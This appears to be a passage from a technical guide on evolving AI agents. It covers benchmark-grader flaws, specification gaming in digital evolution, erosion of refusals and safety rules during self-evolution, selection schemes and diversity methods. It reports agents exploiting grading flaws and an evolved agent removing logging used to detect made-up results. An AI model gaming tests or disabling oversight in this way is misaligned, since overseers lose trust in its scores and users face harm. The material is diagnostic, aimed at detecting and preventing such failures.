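Some methods improved scores by 10 to 40 points, far too much for noise to explain. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains on twelve benchmarks. For each gain, they picked the evolved instruction that seemed most responsible and added only that instruction to the unevolved agent. Among the 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, this recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

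Many of these sentences worked because of a flaw in the test. In SpreadsheetBench, the grader read spreadsheet formulas without calculating them, so a correct formula counted as an empty cell. The added sentence told the agent to write numbers instead. In LiveMathematicianBench, 85 questions included the option that a stronger result could be proven, and this option was correct every time.

The researchers then repaired the tests and scored the same agents again. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. For GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's models, the results included:

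| Benchmark | Flaw | Score before and after evolution, original test | Same agents, repaired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Formulas count as empty | 35.3% → 73.7% | 69.4% → 75.3% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Grader accepts only a bare whole number | 11.5% → 51.0% | 80.3% → 82.8% |
| LiveMathematicianBench | One option is always correct | 37.0% → 73.8% | 60.8% → 59.6% |
| HotpotQA (questions about several articles) | Grader rejects correct answers in other words | 51.2% → 57.9% | 83.8% → 89.2% |

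The unevolved agent could solve 80% of the AIME problems, but the original grader rejected most of its correct answers. Through evolution, the agent mainly learned the answer format, as hyperagents did when they learned to judge research papers.

Some large gains remained. On HotpotQA, one method helped agents find more of the relevant articles, and 5 to 8 points of its gain remained after the repair. On ALFWorld, where the audit found no flaw, two scaffold methods added 16 to 32 points with two of the models, largely because the starting agent remembered only its last two steps. In one search, changing that setting alone added 29 points. Because each sentence in the audit was chosen with knowledge of the evolved text, the results show that one sentence was enough to produce most of a gain, but they don't show that the rest of the text was useless.

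Noise can make flawed tests more harmful by hiding small real improvements while leaving large shortcuts visible. Writing numbers instead of formulas raised scores by about 30 points under SpreadsheetBench's original grader, and all eight SkillOpt-Lite searches with the smallest model produced agents that did this. Under the repaired grader, it raised scores by about 6 points, because the new software could not calculate some formulas, and only 2 of 12 newly evolved agents did it. On a validation set of 39 tasks, 6 points is two or three tasks, about as much as scores vary by chance.

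### Unintended solutions in digital evolution

Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures have encountered flawed tests for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 cases drawn from these researchers' first-hand accounts.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, scoring them by their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would walk, but tall, rigid creatures evolved that reached a high speed by falling over. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

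The first fix for a flawed test can also fail. Peter Krcah scored creatures on jumping by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then measured how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This time, creatures evolved that had a heavy head on a long pole and tipped over, swinging their foot into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times higher, and Krcah discovered the problem only by watching them.

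GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty programs, scores each program by the number of tests it passes. For a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score compared a program's output with the correct answers in a set of files. One program deleted the files, after which the scoring code gave perfect scores to every program in the population. Running each agent in its own copy of the test environment would have limited the damage to one score. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) mentions a newer case, in which the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the logging that its detector of made-up results relied on.

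Flaws can also lie in the test data or the simulator. In one experiment, neural networks were supposed to learn which objects were edible, but food and poison always alternated. The networks that evolved ignored the objects and did the opposite of whatever had last brought a reward. In another, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake landing aircraft. Some solutions produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the simulator recorded it as zero and scored the landing as perfectly gentle. Feldt became suspicious because nearly perfect solutions to a hard problem had appeared almost at once.

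Evolved programs have also behaved differently during tests than outside them. The collection's editors chose the most striking cases, so it does not show how common these problems are. But Lehman and colleagues think a gap between the intended goal and the measured one is probably the most common surprise in digital evolution.

### When one agent's score depends on others

When agents compete, they can evolve unwanted behaviour even if the test measures exactly what its designer wants. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) evolved robots that searched an arena for food. Each robot could emit blue light that the others could detect with their cameras.

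Within a few generations, the robots became good at finding food but still emitted light at random. Since they gathered around the food, their light revealed its position and attracted competitors. This gave an advantage to robots that emitted less light near food, and their behaviour spread. Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* reports that after about 500 generations, around 60% of the robots never emitted light near food, while around 10% emitted light there most of the time.

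The robots never completely stopped signalling. As light became a poorer guide to food, the robots gained less by hiding their own, and selection became too weak to remove the remaining signals. Their reactions to light also varied, with about a third strongly attracted to it and another third avoiding it.

Competition for food was enough to produce concealment, though no one rewarded it directly and the robots did not need to intend it. A search in which agents compete for a fixed reward is therefore likely to select against sharing useful information, even if the reward is correct. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this, because a robot without competitors gains nothing by keeping its light off.

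### Safety losses that the score leaves out

A task score can also be accurate but incomplete. A test that measures only how well agents write code doesn't penalize agents that also write harmful code. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tests whether agents become less safe when they change their own weights, notes, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps in which an agent calls its model).

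Their workflow experiment is the closest to an evolutionary search. They used a program called AFlow to improve a coding agent's workflow for 20 rounds, scoring it only on ordinary programming problems. The agent refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code before the search and 5.6% afterwards, while the rate at which harmful requests succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The harmless-looking new workflow wrote three answers and chose one. For harmful requests, it could choose a more detailed answer with working malicious code over one that only imitated such code by printing text. The drop of 31 percentage points comes from one workflow and one model, Qwen2.5-72B, but it is hard to attribute to noise.

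In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent wrote down strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repair. With these notes in its prompt, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to use the notes only as references raised the rate to 66.9%. A search that passes notes from parent to offspring could spread this drop in refusals to a whole lineage. Shao and colleagues also tried further safety training for a model that had trained itself, and a safety instruction for the workflow. Both helped, but neither restored the original level of safety.

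Later work found similar losses in safety elsewhere. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), models from three families refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests at first, but only about 70% to 75% after 500 steps of self-training. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found losses even when agents learned only from harmless tasks. A main cause was experience that emphasized carrying out instructions. Adding examples of refusals reduced these losses but also made agents refuse harmless requests. Most of this evidence concerns text and code. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) lists only one screen-based case, in which an agent's rate of unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

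### More precise scores can remove more safeguards

In one test of how a search can lose written safety rules, So and colleagues gave an agent notes containing several people's passwords, along with four overlapping rules telling it to use only the right ones. In each of eight generations, the search program proposed deleting one rule at random and compared the agent with and without that rule on 40 tasks, about one in ten of which contained another person's password.

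Deleting one rule usually caused almost no new misuse, because another rule still prevented it. It also made little difference to task performance, so whether the program accepted the deletion depended on noise. When the program accepted any agent that solved more tasks than its parent, it accepted 48% of the deletions, and five of six searches ended with an unsafe agent. When it used a statistical test for improvement, it accepted 4%, and none of six searches ended with an unsafe agent. But the test also accepted a real improvement of 7.5 points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the simpler method.

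The statistical test did not help when a safety rule really lowered the score. In a simulated computer-maintenance job, one rule required the agent to ask an owner before deleting data, and the experimenters made some owners fail to reply. When this rule lowered the score by 15 points, all six searches kept safe agents if the test used 20 tasks per comparison, but all six lost them if it used 40. The larger test was better at detecting that removing the rule raised the score, so it accepted the removal more reliably.

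Losing a rule may have no visible effect until something else changes, such as the model. One search that included checks for misuse still deleted three of the four password rules. Its final agent misused passwords in 2.5% of runs with the original model but in 57.5% with a weaker one.

In 393 of the 411 searches, the experimenters planted the deletions, so the results do not show how often a language model would propose them. In the other 18, the model rewrote the agent's instructions freely. It rarely deleted whole safety rules, but it weakened some of them, and on their own the weakened versions let through 19 percentage points more harm than the originals. Two precautions preserved the overlapping protection: keeping safety rules out of the genotype, and accepting an agent only if it stays safe when any one of its remaining rules is removed.

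### Checks that separate the faults

When an evolved agent appears better than its parent, three checks can help find out why. They differ in whether they use new runs, new tasks or a new grader:

| Check | If the lead was luck | If the agent only suits the search's own tasks | If the grader is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh runs on the same tasks | Lead shrinks | Lead remains | Lead remains |
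| Fresh runs on held-out tasks, same grader | Lead shrinks | Lead shrinks | Lead usually remains |
| Same answers, repaired grader | Lead remains | Lead remains | Lead shrinks |

Repeated scoring should leave out the run that got the agent selected, since that run is more likely to have been lucky. Held-out tasks, which the search has never used, cannot expose a flaw they share with the tasks used in the search. The inflated SpreadsheetBench scores in the audit came from held-out tasks that used the same faulty grader. To find such flaws, a person can read the highest-scoring answers, compare the grader with the benchmark's official version, and test whether one added sentence gives an unevolved agent the same gain.

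The tests should also come from outside the evolving system. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that tests written by the system can favour a new version that does worse on an independent evaluation.

Strict checks can reject real improvements too. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested all the candidates, including those the search had rejected, on 56 extra tasks, three times each. Many appeared to meet the target for improvement, but only two had passed the original validation on 48 tasks. Some of the others may have met the target by luck, so the number of missed improvements is uncertain.

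Measuring how an agent works can give a clearer signal than measuring whether it succeeds. Zeng and colleagues recorded how often an agent's checks on its own work left error messages visible. The noise variance of this measure was 13 to 57 times smaller than that of the pass-or-fail result. The measure can reveal changes in behaviour with fewer runs, but using it as the score would create another flawed test, because an agent could run more checks without solving more tasks.

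A search also needs a rule for when every agent fails a safety check. Many searches keep the current agent if they reject all its proposed replacements. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that this leaves the current agent running even when it has failed the check too.

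## Choosing parents and setting selection pressure

A score affects evolution only through the rule that turns scores into offspring. One search might give its best agent two offspring on average, while another with the same agents and scores gives it seven. If the best type starts as one agent in 100, it makes up about 8% of the first population and 97% of the second after three generations.

### Four selection rules

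Score-proportional selection, also called roulette-wheel selection, gives each agent a chance of becoming a parent equal to its share of the total score. Rank selection sorts the agents by score and sets each one's chance by its position alone. In the usual linear version, the chance falls by the same amount from each place to the next. Truncation selection keeps a fixed top share, such as the best 20%, and gives every agent in it an equal chance. Tournament selection draws k agents at random, makes the best of them a parent, and repeats the draw for each offspring.

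With five agents, the chance of becoming the parent of any one offspring might look like this:

| Score | Score-proportional | Score-proportional, 100 added to every score | Linear rank | Truncation, best two | Tournament, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30% | 23% | 40% | 50% | 36% |
| 50 | 25% | 21% | 30% | 50% | 28% |
| 40 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 30 | 15% | 19% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
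| 20 | 10% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The worst agent wins a tournament only if the program draws it twice, which has a 1-in-25 chance here and hardly ever happens in large populations. *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (Goldberg and Deb, 1991) showed that in large populations, two-agent tournaments and the steepest linear ranking have the same effect on average. Tournaments are easier to run on many machines at once because each one compares only k agents, while the other rules need the scores of the whole population.

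### Why score-proportional selection depends on the scale

Suppose one type of agent scores 1 and another scores 2. Under score-proportional selection, the better type leaves twice as many offspring. If every agent gets 100 extra points, say for answering in a valid format, the scores become 101 and 102, and the better type leaves only about 1% more offspring. Starting from 1% of the population, the better type needs 14 generations to reach 99% without the extra points and 933 with them. Selection weakens because the added points shrink the ratio between the scores. Multiplying every score by ten would have no effect, since the ratio would stay the same.

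The same thing happens during a successful run, because selection removes the weak agents and leaves a group with similar scores. Goldberg and Deb's formula for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives about 460 generations for the best of 100 agents to take over. By the end, agents that score 1.00 are competing with agents that score 0.99. Early in a run, the pressure can be far too strong. If one agent scores 50 and the other 99 score 1 each, the first agent will have on average 34 offspring in the next generation.

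One correction first subtracts a baseline from every score, equal to the population's mean minus a small multiple of its standard deviation. With two equally common types and a multiple of two, scores of 1 and 2 become 0.5 and 1.5, and so do scores of 101 and 102. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) includes this correction in its comparison.

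Rank, truncation and tournament selection avoid the problem because they use only the order of the scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine's weighting only partly avoids it, because agents that score 90% and 95% get nearly equal score factors (0.982 and 0.989).

### How fast the best type takes over

Takeover time is the number of generations that selection alone, without mutation, needs to fill a population with copies of its best member. Goldberg and Deb introduced it as a way to compare selection rules, and for tournaments the calculation is short. A tournament fails to pick the best type only if all k agents in it belong to other types. If the other types make up a share Q of the population, their share in the next generation is therefore Q^k on average. A best type that starts as one agent in 100 then has, after t generations, a share of

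1 − 0.99^(k^t).

| Generation | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 7% |
| 2 | 4% | 9% | 39% |
| 3 | 8% | 24% | 97% |
| 5 | 28% | 91% | 100% |
| 7 | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

In tournament selection with tournament size k, the best type's share grows about k-fold per generation while it is rare. It takes over a population of N agents in roughly (ln N + ln ln N)/ln k generations. With k = 2, that is 8.8 generations for 100 agents and about 16.5 for 10,000, so making the population 100 times larger less than doubles the takeover time. Truncation selection can be as fast as a large tournament. Keeping the best 20% multiplies the best type's share by five each generation, from 1% to 5%, 25% and then 100%.

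Noisy scores slow this down. In the single-run example of the previous section, the better of two random agents got the higher score only 63% of the time. If the best type wins 63% of its two-agent tournaments against other types, it grows 1.26-fold per generation instead of twofold. It then takes 36 generations to pass 99% of the population, assuming the search retests every agent each generation.

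### How a search loses its best agent

The takeover formula assumes that every generation produces the average outcome. In a real population, the program may never draw the best agent. With 100 agents and k = 2, the best agent is missing from a given tournament with probability 0.99² = 0.9801. Producing 100 offspring takes 100 tournaments, so the chance that the best agent leaves no offspring is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

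Even if it does leave offspring, there may be only one or two of them, and chance can eliminate those in the next generation. The table gives the prospects of a new type that starts as a single agent among 100, for different average numbers of offspring while it is rare:

| Average offspring | No offspring in the first generation | Lineage lasts and takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no advantage) | 37% | 1% |
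| 1.1 | 33% | 18% |
| 1.26 | 28% | 38% |
| 2 | 13% | 80% |
| 7 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

An improvement that gives an agent 10% more offspring disappears about four times out of five. The same improvement may have to arise several times before it spreads.

Chance also removes more of the ordinary agents than early estimates suggested. A widely used approximation put the share of a population that leaves no offspring at 25% for a tournament size of k = 2. Motoki's *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes* gives the exact figure as 43%. The approximation was too low because it ignored good agents that miss out by bad luck. The share is 67% for k = 7, and 37% even when parents are chosen at random.

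The program can avoid some of this noise by shuffling the population and splitting it into pairs, then doing both again, instead of drawing agents at random. Every agent then enters exactly two tournaments, so a single best agent wins both and is certain to have two offspring. When Gulayeva and colleagues gave all agents equal scores, populations of 100 took an average of about 396 generations to become uniform under a close variant of this method, compared with about 175 under roulette-wheel selection.

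### Types that make no difference to the score

If all N agents are equally good, drift still ends with a population that descends from just one of them. Each agent is equally likely to be that ancestor, so each has a 1/N chance. A neutral type that starts as a single agent therefore takes over 1% of the time in a population of 100 and 5% of the time in a population of 20.

A population whose members all have equal scores becomes uniform slowly. In roulette-wheel experiments, Gulayeva and colleagues found that populations of 100, 200 and 400 took on average about 205, 394 and 818 generations. That is about two generations per agent, so a population of 20 might take around 40 generations.

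Traits that the score doesn't measure are neutral under selection. If an agent lost one of the overlapping password rules from So and colleagues, that deletion would therefore spread only by chance on its own. But offspring inherit the whole genotype, so if the same agent also gained a better search tool, the deletion spreads with the tool. With k = 7, it could be in almost every agent three generations later. Separating the two changes usually requires crossover rather than copying with mutation.

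### What elitism protects

Elitism copies the best agent, or the best few, unchanged into the next generation. This eliminates the 13% risk of losing the best agent, whatever the value of k, and also protects that agent from harmful mutations. It doesn't protect an agent in fifth place, even if that agent has an unusual ability that might have mattered later.

Elitism preserves the agents with the highest recorded scores, so a lucky score can stall the search, as in Zeng and colleagues' experiments. Retesting the elite agents in each generation and ranking them by the average of all their runs reduces this risk, and it requires few extra runs because there are so few elites.

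Many searches replace one agent at a time instead of a whole generation. They add a new agent and delete the worst, so the best always survives. Deleting the worst is itself a strong form of selection. Goldberg and Deb analysed one such program, Genitor. By the time the number of new agents equalled the population size, its best type would grow about 2.7-fold even if parents were chosen at random, and up to 7.4-fold with Genitor's ranking rule. The total selection pressure depends on both parent choice and deletion, so the best type can still take over quickly when parent selection is gentle but deletion is strict. In a search that never deletes anything from its archive, all the pressure comes from the choice of parents.

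A search that always keeps its best agent can even favour weak parents. In *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure*, Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues (2021) studied strings of bits that score higher the more unequal their numbers of ones and zeros. The task was to find both of the top-scoring strings, all ones and all zeros. They proved that if parents are chosen at random, the population soon settles on one side, and finding the other top-scoring string then almost always takes exponentially long. Always choosing the worst string as the parent finds both efficiently in large enough populations.

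Corus and colleagues do not recommend that rule in general, because the worst agent may be at a dead end and the program would keep choosing it. Making the loser of a small tournament the parent worked better. On two standard optimisation problems, it found better solutions than random choice, although on one of them, separate single-agent searches did better than all the populations. Searches for AI agents are far from these conditions. Their scores are noisy, and the proof of efficiency requires more agents than the genotype has bits, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in its whole run.

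### Strong or weak pressure

In a search limited to ten generations of 100 agents, with k = 7, nearly the whole population descends from a single agent from the first generation by generation three, and the remaining seven generations test variations on that agent. This is efficient if that agent was the right one to build on, but early scores are a poor guide to that, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's results for lineages showed. With k = 2, several lineages survive for most of the run, but each gets fewer tests.

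Strong selection pressure also favors agents that scored well by luck. In the earlier example, with 2 points of true variation and 4.5 of noise, winners of seven-agent tournaments score about 6.7 points above average but are truly only 1.1 points better. Two-agent tournaments would achieve the same 1.1-point gain if scores were perfectly accurate. Raising k can therefore make up for noisy scores in the short run, but it leaves 67% of the agents without offspring instead of 43%, and many of the agents it discards are as good as those it keeps.

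If the pressure is too weak, the search tests too many offspring of mediocre parents. Weak pressure also lowers the error threshold, so the search can lose its best type to mutation. If 60% of a language model's edits do damage and k = 2, the best type leaves an average of only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 undamaged offspring, so it dies out unless elitism or an archive preserves it. With k = 3, the average rises to 1.2.

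Experiments on searches that use language models mostly favour moderate selection pressure. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) compared three rules for choosing parents in a system that evolves programs. Always changing the current best program gave fast early gains and then a plateau, while always starting again from the first program did worst. A weighted draw based on score and number of offspring kept improving and ended with the best result. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, always using the best agent as the parent also did worse than a weighted draw.

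In other experiments, the choice of parent hardly mattered. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) tested programs that pack items into bins, with a budget of 200 language model calls per search. On easy problems, building on selected parents had no significant advantage over asking the model for a fresh program every time. On harder ones, recombining programs from a stored population helped, but a simple loop of parent and offspring still did not. When a model can solve a task in one attempt, selection can add little, so a batch of fresh attempts with the same budget is a useful comparison to run before adjusting k.

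The best selection pressure also depends on the length of the run. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites evidence that the ranking of search strategies can reverse when the budget changes. If strong pressure causes a plateau after 50 iterations, a search that stops at 40 is unaffected, so a pilot run much shorter than the real one will tend to make strong pressure look better than it is.

### Reading a run's records

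To diagnose the pressure, the search has to record each agent's parent, every score it received and how many offspring it left. These are the main signs:

| Record | Pressure may be too strong | Pressure may be too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Family tree | After a few generations, all agents share one recent ancestor | Poor lineages keep getting offspring late in the run |
| Offspring per agent | One or two agents produce nearly all of them | Good and bad agents produce about equally many |
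| Parents' average score | Far above the population's average | Almost the same as the population's average |
| Score over time | Rises quickly, then stops | Good agents appear and vanish, and the average barely moves |
| Fresh runs of the top agent | Much worse than its recorded score | Confirm its score, yet it has few offspring |

No single sign is conclusive. Scores also level off when agents have solved nearly everything in the test, or when the language model stops generating useful ideas. Drift can also leave all agents with a shared ancestor, but it usually takes about two generations per agent, or about 200 generations for a population of 100. If 100 agents all descend from one ancestor after only five generations, selection is almost certainly the reason.

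The parents' average score is easiest to interpret in units of the population's standard deviation. Miller and Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* uses order statistics to predict how selection pressure rises with tournament size, k. If scores are normally distributed, parents should on average score 0.56 standard deviations above the population mean with k = 2, 0.85 with k = 3 and 1.35 with k = 7. A much smaller gap suggests that something other than score is determining which agents reproduce, such as a bug in the program or how quickly agents finish their tests.

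### Adjusting the pressure

If fresh runs show that the top scores were lucky, researchers should add more test runs before changing the selection rule. Weaker selection would preserve more alternatives but would not help identify the good ones, and stronger selection would promote more agents that scored well by luck.

When the scores are reliable enough, the simplest way to adjust selection pressure is to change the tournament size k by one or two at a time. For weaker pressure than k = 2 gives, the program can let the better of two agents win with a fixed probability p. The best agent then has about 2p offspring on average, or 1.5 when p = 0.75. Under truncation, keeping the best 50% instead of the best 20% means the best agent's descendants take over a population of 100 in seven generations rather than three.

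A search can also mix two selection rules. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) describes searches that choose some parents uniformly from the archive and the rest by score. If a search with 50 agents in its archive takes the best one 70% of the time and a random one otherwise, the best agent has a 70.6% chance of being chosen and each of the others has a 0.6% chance. Every agent can still be chosen, but the second-best is no more likely to be chosen than the worst. Using tournaments instead of always taking the best agent in that 70% of cases would correct this.

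Selection pressure can change during a run. Goldberg and Deb suggested starting gently and increasing it, so that the search settles large differences first without discarding smaller ones it cannot yet detect. A search could use k = 2 for most of its budget and k = 4 towards the end, when there is no time left to develop alternatives. In *EvoX* (2026), a language model rewrites the selection program during the run, including its rules for when to refine a parent and when to ask for a structural change. The designer then does not have to fix a schedule in advance, but the pressure is harder to reconstruct afterwards unless the search stores every version of the program.

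Comparing two settings requires repeated searches with each, for the reasons Zeng and colleagues gave. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) compares four selection rules in the same code, which removes many other differences. But it reports only one search of 100 iterations per rule, so a lead of a few points could be luck. If the budget covers only one search, a moderate setting such as k = 2 or 3, with an elite that the search keeps re-testing, is easier to defend than a setting chosen from a single pilot.

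## Keeping a population diverse and measuring its diversity

A search improves by choosing among agents that differ, but each choice leaves fewer differences for the next one. Under score-proportional selection, copying alone raises the average score in one generation by

V/m,

where m is the current average and V is the variance of the scores. If half the agents score 1 and half score 2, m is 1.5 and V is 0.25, so the average rises by 0.17. Once 99% of them score 2, V is only 0.0099 and the average rises by 0.005. From then on, progress depends on mutation, and nearly every mutation starts from the same parent.

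Losing diversity is a problem if the population has settled on a design that no small change can improve, because the search may have deleted the agents that could have evolved into a better one. Those agents may also have had abilities that would become useful if the tools, tasks or underlying model changed. Raising the mutation rate restores some variation but also damages good agents. Most methods for preserving diversity instead change which agents compete with each other.

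### Fitness sharing and islands

Fitness sharing, which Goldberg and Richardson introduced in 1987, divides each agent's score by the number of agents close to it, including itself. Suppose 80 agents have one design and score 60 each, while 20 have another and score 30. Under ordinary score-proportional selection, the second design's expected share of the population falls from 20% to 11%, 6% and then 3% over three generations. With sharing, the scores become 60/80 = 0.75 and 30/20 = 1.5. The two groups' totals are 60 and 30, so the second design gets a third of the offspring, whatever its share was before.

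Sharing works less smoothly with tournaments, because the size of a lead doesn't affect who wins. With two-agent tournaments, the second design's expected share would go from 20% to 36%, 13%, 24% and then 43% over four generations, because whichever design is rare enough wins every tournament against the other. The designer also has to decide how to measure closeness and how close agents must be to share.

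Islands are groups that evolve separately and exchange a few agents at intervals. They delay a takeover by one type but don't prevent it. For example, a search could put 100 agents on a ring of four islands, use two-agent tournaments, and copy each island's best agent to the next island every ten generations. The best type would fill its own island of 25 in about six generations. If its migrants survived, it would reach the last island in generation 30 and fill it by about generation 36. In a single population of 100, it would take over in about nine generations. The delay gives the other islands time to develop something better, but each island has only a quarter of the agents.

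### Choosing parents by individual tasks

An agent's average score can hide a rare ability. Lexicase selection avoids averages by comparing agents on one task at a time. To choose each parent, the program shuffles the tasks and keeps only the agents with the best result on the first one. Among these, it keeps those with the best result on the second task, and so on until one agent is left. If several remain after the last task, it picks one at random.

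GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a method for evolving prompts, uses a related rule. A language model reads the record of a prompt's test runs and rewrites the prompt. If the new version beats its parent on a small batch of tasks, the program scores it on the whole validation set. To choose the next parent, the program finds the prompts that have the best score so far on at least one validation task. It then removes any prompt if another scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The remaining prompts form a Pareto front. The program picks the parent from these at random, with each prompt's chance proportional to the number of tasks on which it has the best score, alone or tied.

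With three agents and five tasks, the rules give these chances:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Average score | Tournament, k = 2 | Lexicase | GEPA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 80% | 56% | 75% | 67% |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 60% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 1, 5 | 40% | 11% | 25% | 33% |

Agent B has the second-best average but gets no offspring under the two task-based rules, because A solves every task B does and one more. Agent C has the worst average but gets more offspring under these rules than in a tournament, because only C solves task 5. GEPA's rule gives C slightly more offspring than lexicase selection does, because it counts task 1 for both A and C, whereas lexicase selection moves on to another task when they tie.

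Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's rule with two alternatives, using the same model, Qwen3 8B, and the same procedure for rewriting prompts. Over four benchmarks, the average score rose from 48.84 to 61.28 with GEPA's rule, to 54.89 when the best prompt was always the parent, and to 53.95 when the program kept a pool of the four best. On an instruction-following benchmark, always using the best prompt lowered the score from 36.90 to 30.44. They report one score per rule and benchmark, with no measure of variation between searches. Zeng and colleagues found that GEPA's apparent gains on Terminal-Bench vanished in fresh runs, so its 6.4-point lead over always using the best prompt is encouraging but needs repeated searches to confirm it.

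*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026) traces one GEPA search on mathematics problems. A prompt with an overall score of 0.912 stayed on the front as a possible parent because it did better on some tasks than another prompt with a higher average. According to *AdaGEPA* (2026), prompts that GEPA excludes from parent selection stay in its records.

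*What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) also chooses parents from a Pareto front, but in proportion to their average scores. If one prompt averages 0.90 and leads on nine tasks, and another averages 0.85 and leads on one, GEPA would choose the second 10% of the time and this version would choose it 49% of the time.

Selecting by individual tasks also makes luck more important. If 20 equally good prompts each have a 5% chance of solving a hard task, there is a 64% chance that at least one solves it and looks like a specialist. Re-running only that task a few times takes little compute and would usually show that the success was luck.

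### Novelty search

Novelty search ignores the score when choosing parents and rewards agents for behaving differently from earlier ones. The designer describes each agent's behaviour with one or more numbers. The program then compares a new agent with the current population and an archive of earlier agents whose behaviour was new at the time. Its novelty is the average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

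ρ(x) = (1/k)·Σ dist(x, μ_i),

where μ_1 to μ_k are those neighbours. Suppose that robots have so far finished their runs 10, 12 and 30 metres along a corridor, and k is 2. A robot that finishes at 11 metres gets a novelty of 1, and one that finishes at 50 metres gets (20 + 38)/2 = 29. Agents above a chosen threshold enter the archive, so the same behaviour earns less the next time.

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested novelty search on simulated robots in mazes. The ordinary search scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal. That score was deceptive because some dead ends lay near the goal and the correct route first led away from it. Novelty search compared the robots' final positions with each other and used the goal only to check whether a robot had reached it.

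| Maze | Novelty search | Score for closeness to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs succeeded | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and the ordinary search about 56,000. In the hard maze, choosing parents by score worked no better than choosing them at random.

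Both searches evolved the robots' networks with NEAT, which already limits competition between networks with different structures. In the hard maze, protecting structural diversity was therefore enough only when the search also rewarded diverse behaviour.

The mazes were built to be deceptive, so the results don't show how often ordinary scores fail this badly. Novelty search also needed a suitable description of behaviour to succeed. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots at opposite ends of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so a robot that had found a new route could get the same description as one that hadn't.

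With the outer walls removed, robots could always find a new place to stop in the empty space outside, and novelty search did not do significantly better than ordinary search. An agent that can write any text or code has a similarly open space, so it can endlessly produce output that is new but useless.

### Working a MAP-Elites grid by hand

Quality-diversity methods look for agents that are both different and good. The best-known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out in full. The designer picks a few features, divides each into ranges, and so gets a grid of cells. Then the search works as follows:

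1. Generate some agents, score them and measure their features. Put each in its cell, keeping only the best one per cell.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and mutate a copy of its agent.
3. Score the offspring and measure its features to find its cell.
4. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it beats the agent there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Return to step 2.

A small grid for coding agents could use two features: the average number of steps per task, in three ranges, and whether the agent tests its own code on most tasks. Starting with two agents, an invented run might go like this:

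| Agent | Parent | Steps | Tests its code | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 8 | Rarely | 50 | Kept, cell empty |
| 2 | None | 20 | Rarely | 55 | Kept, cell empty |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | Rarely | 45 | Discarded, agent 1 is better |
| 4 | 2 | 35 | Usually | 20 | Kept, cell empty |
| 5 | 2 | 25 | Rarely | 60 | Kept, replaces agent 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 22 | Usually | 70 | Kept, cell empty |

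At the end, the grid contains four agents:

| | Under 10 steps | 10 to 30 steps | Over 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely tests its code | Agent 1: 50 | Agent 5: 60 | Empty |
| Usually tests its code | Empty | Agent 6: 70 | Agent 4: 20 |

The search keeps agent 4, which scored 20, because its cell was empty, but discards agent 3, which scored 45. A search that kept only the highest scorers would have dropped agent 4, the parent of the best agent in this example. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive also keeps weak agents, but it doesn't check whether they behave differently from the rest.

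MAP-Elites keeps only the highest-scoring agent in each cell and does not select between cells, so agent 4 is as likely to be the next parent as agent 6. When scores are noisy, the program should re-test the agents it keeps, as with elitism.

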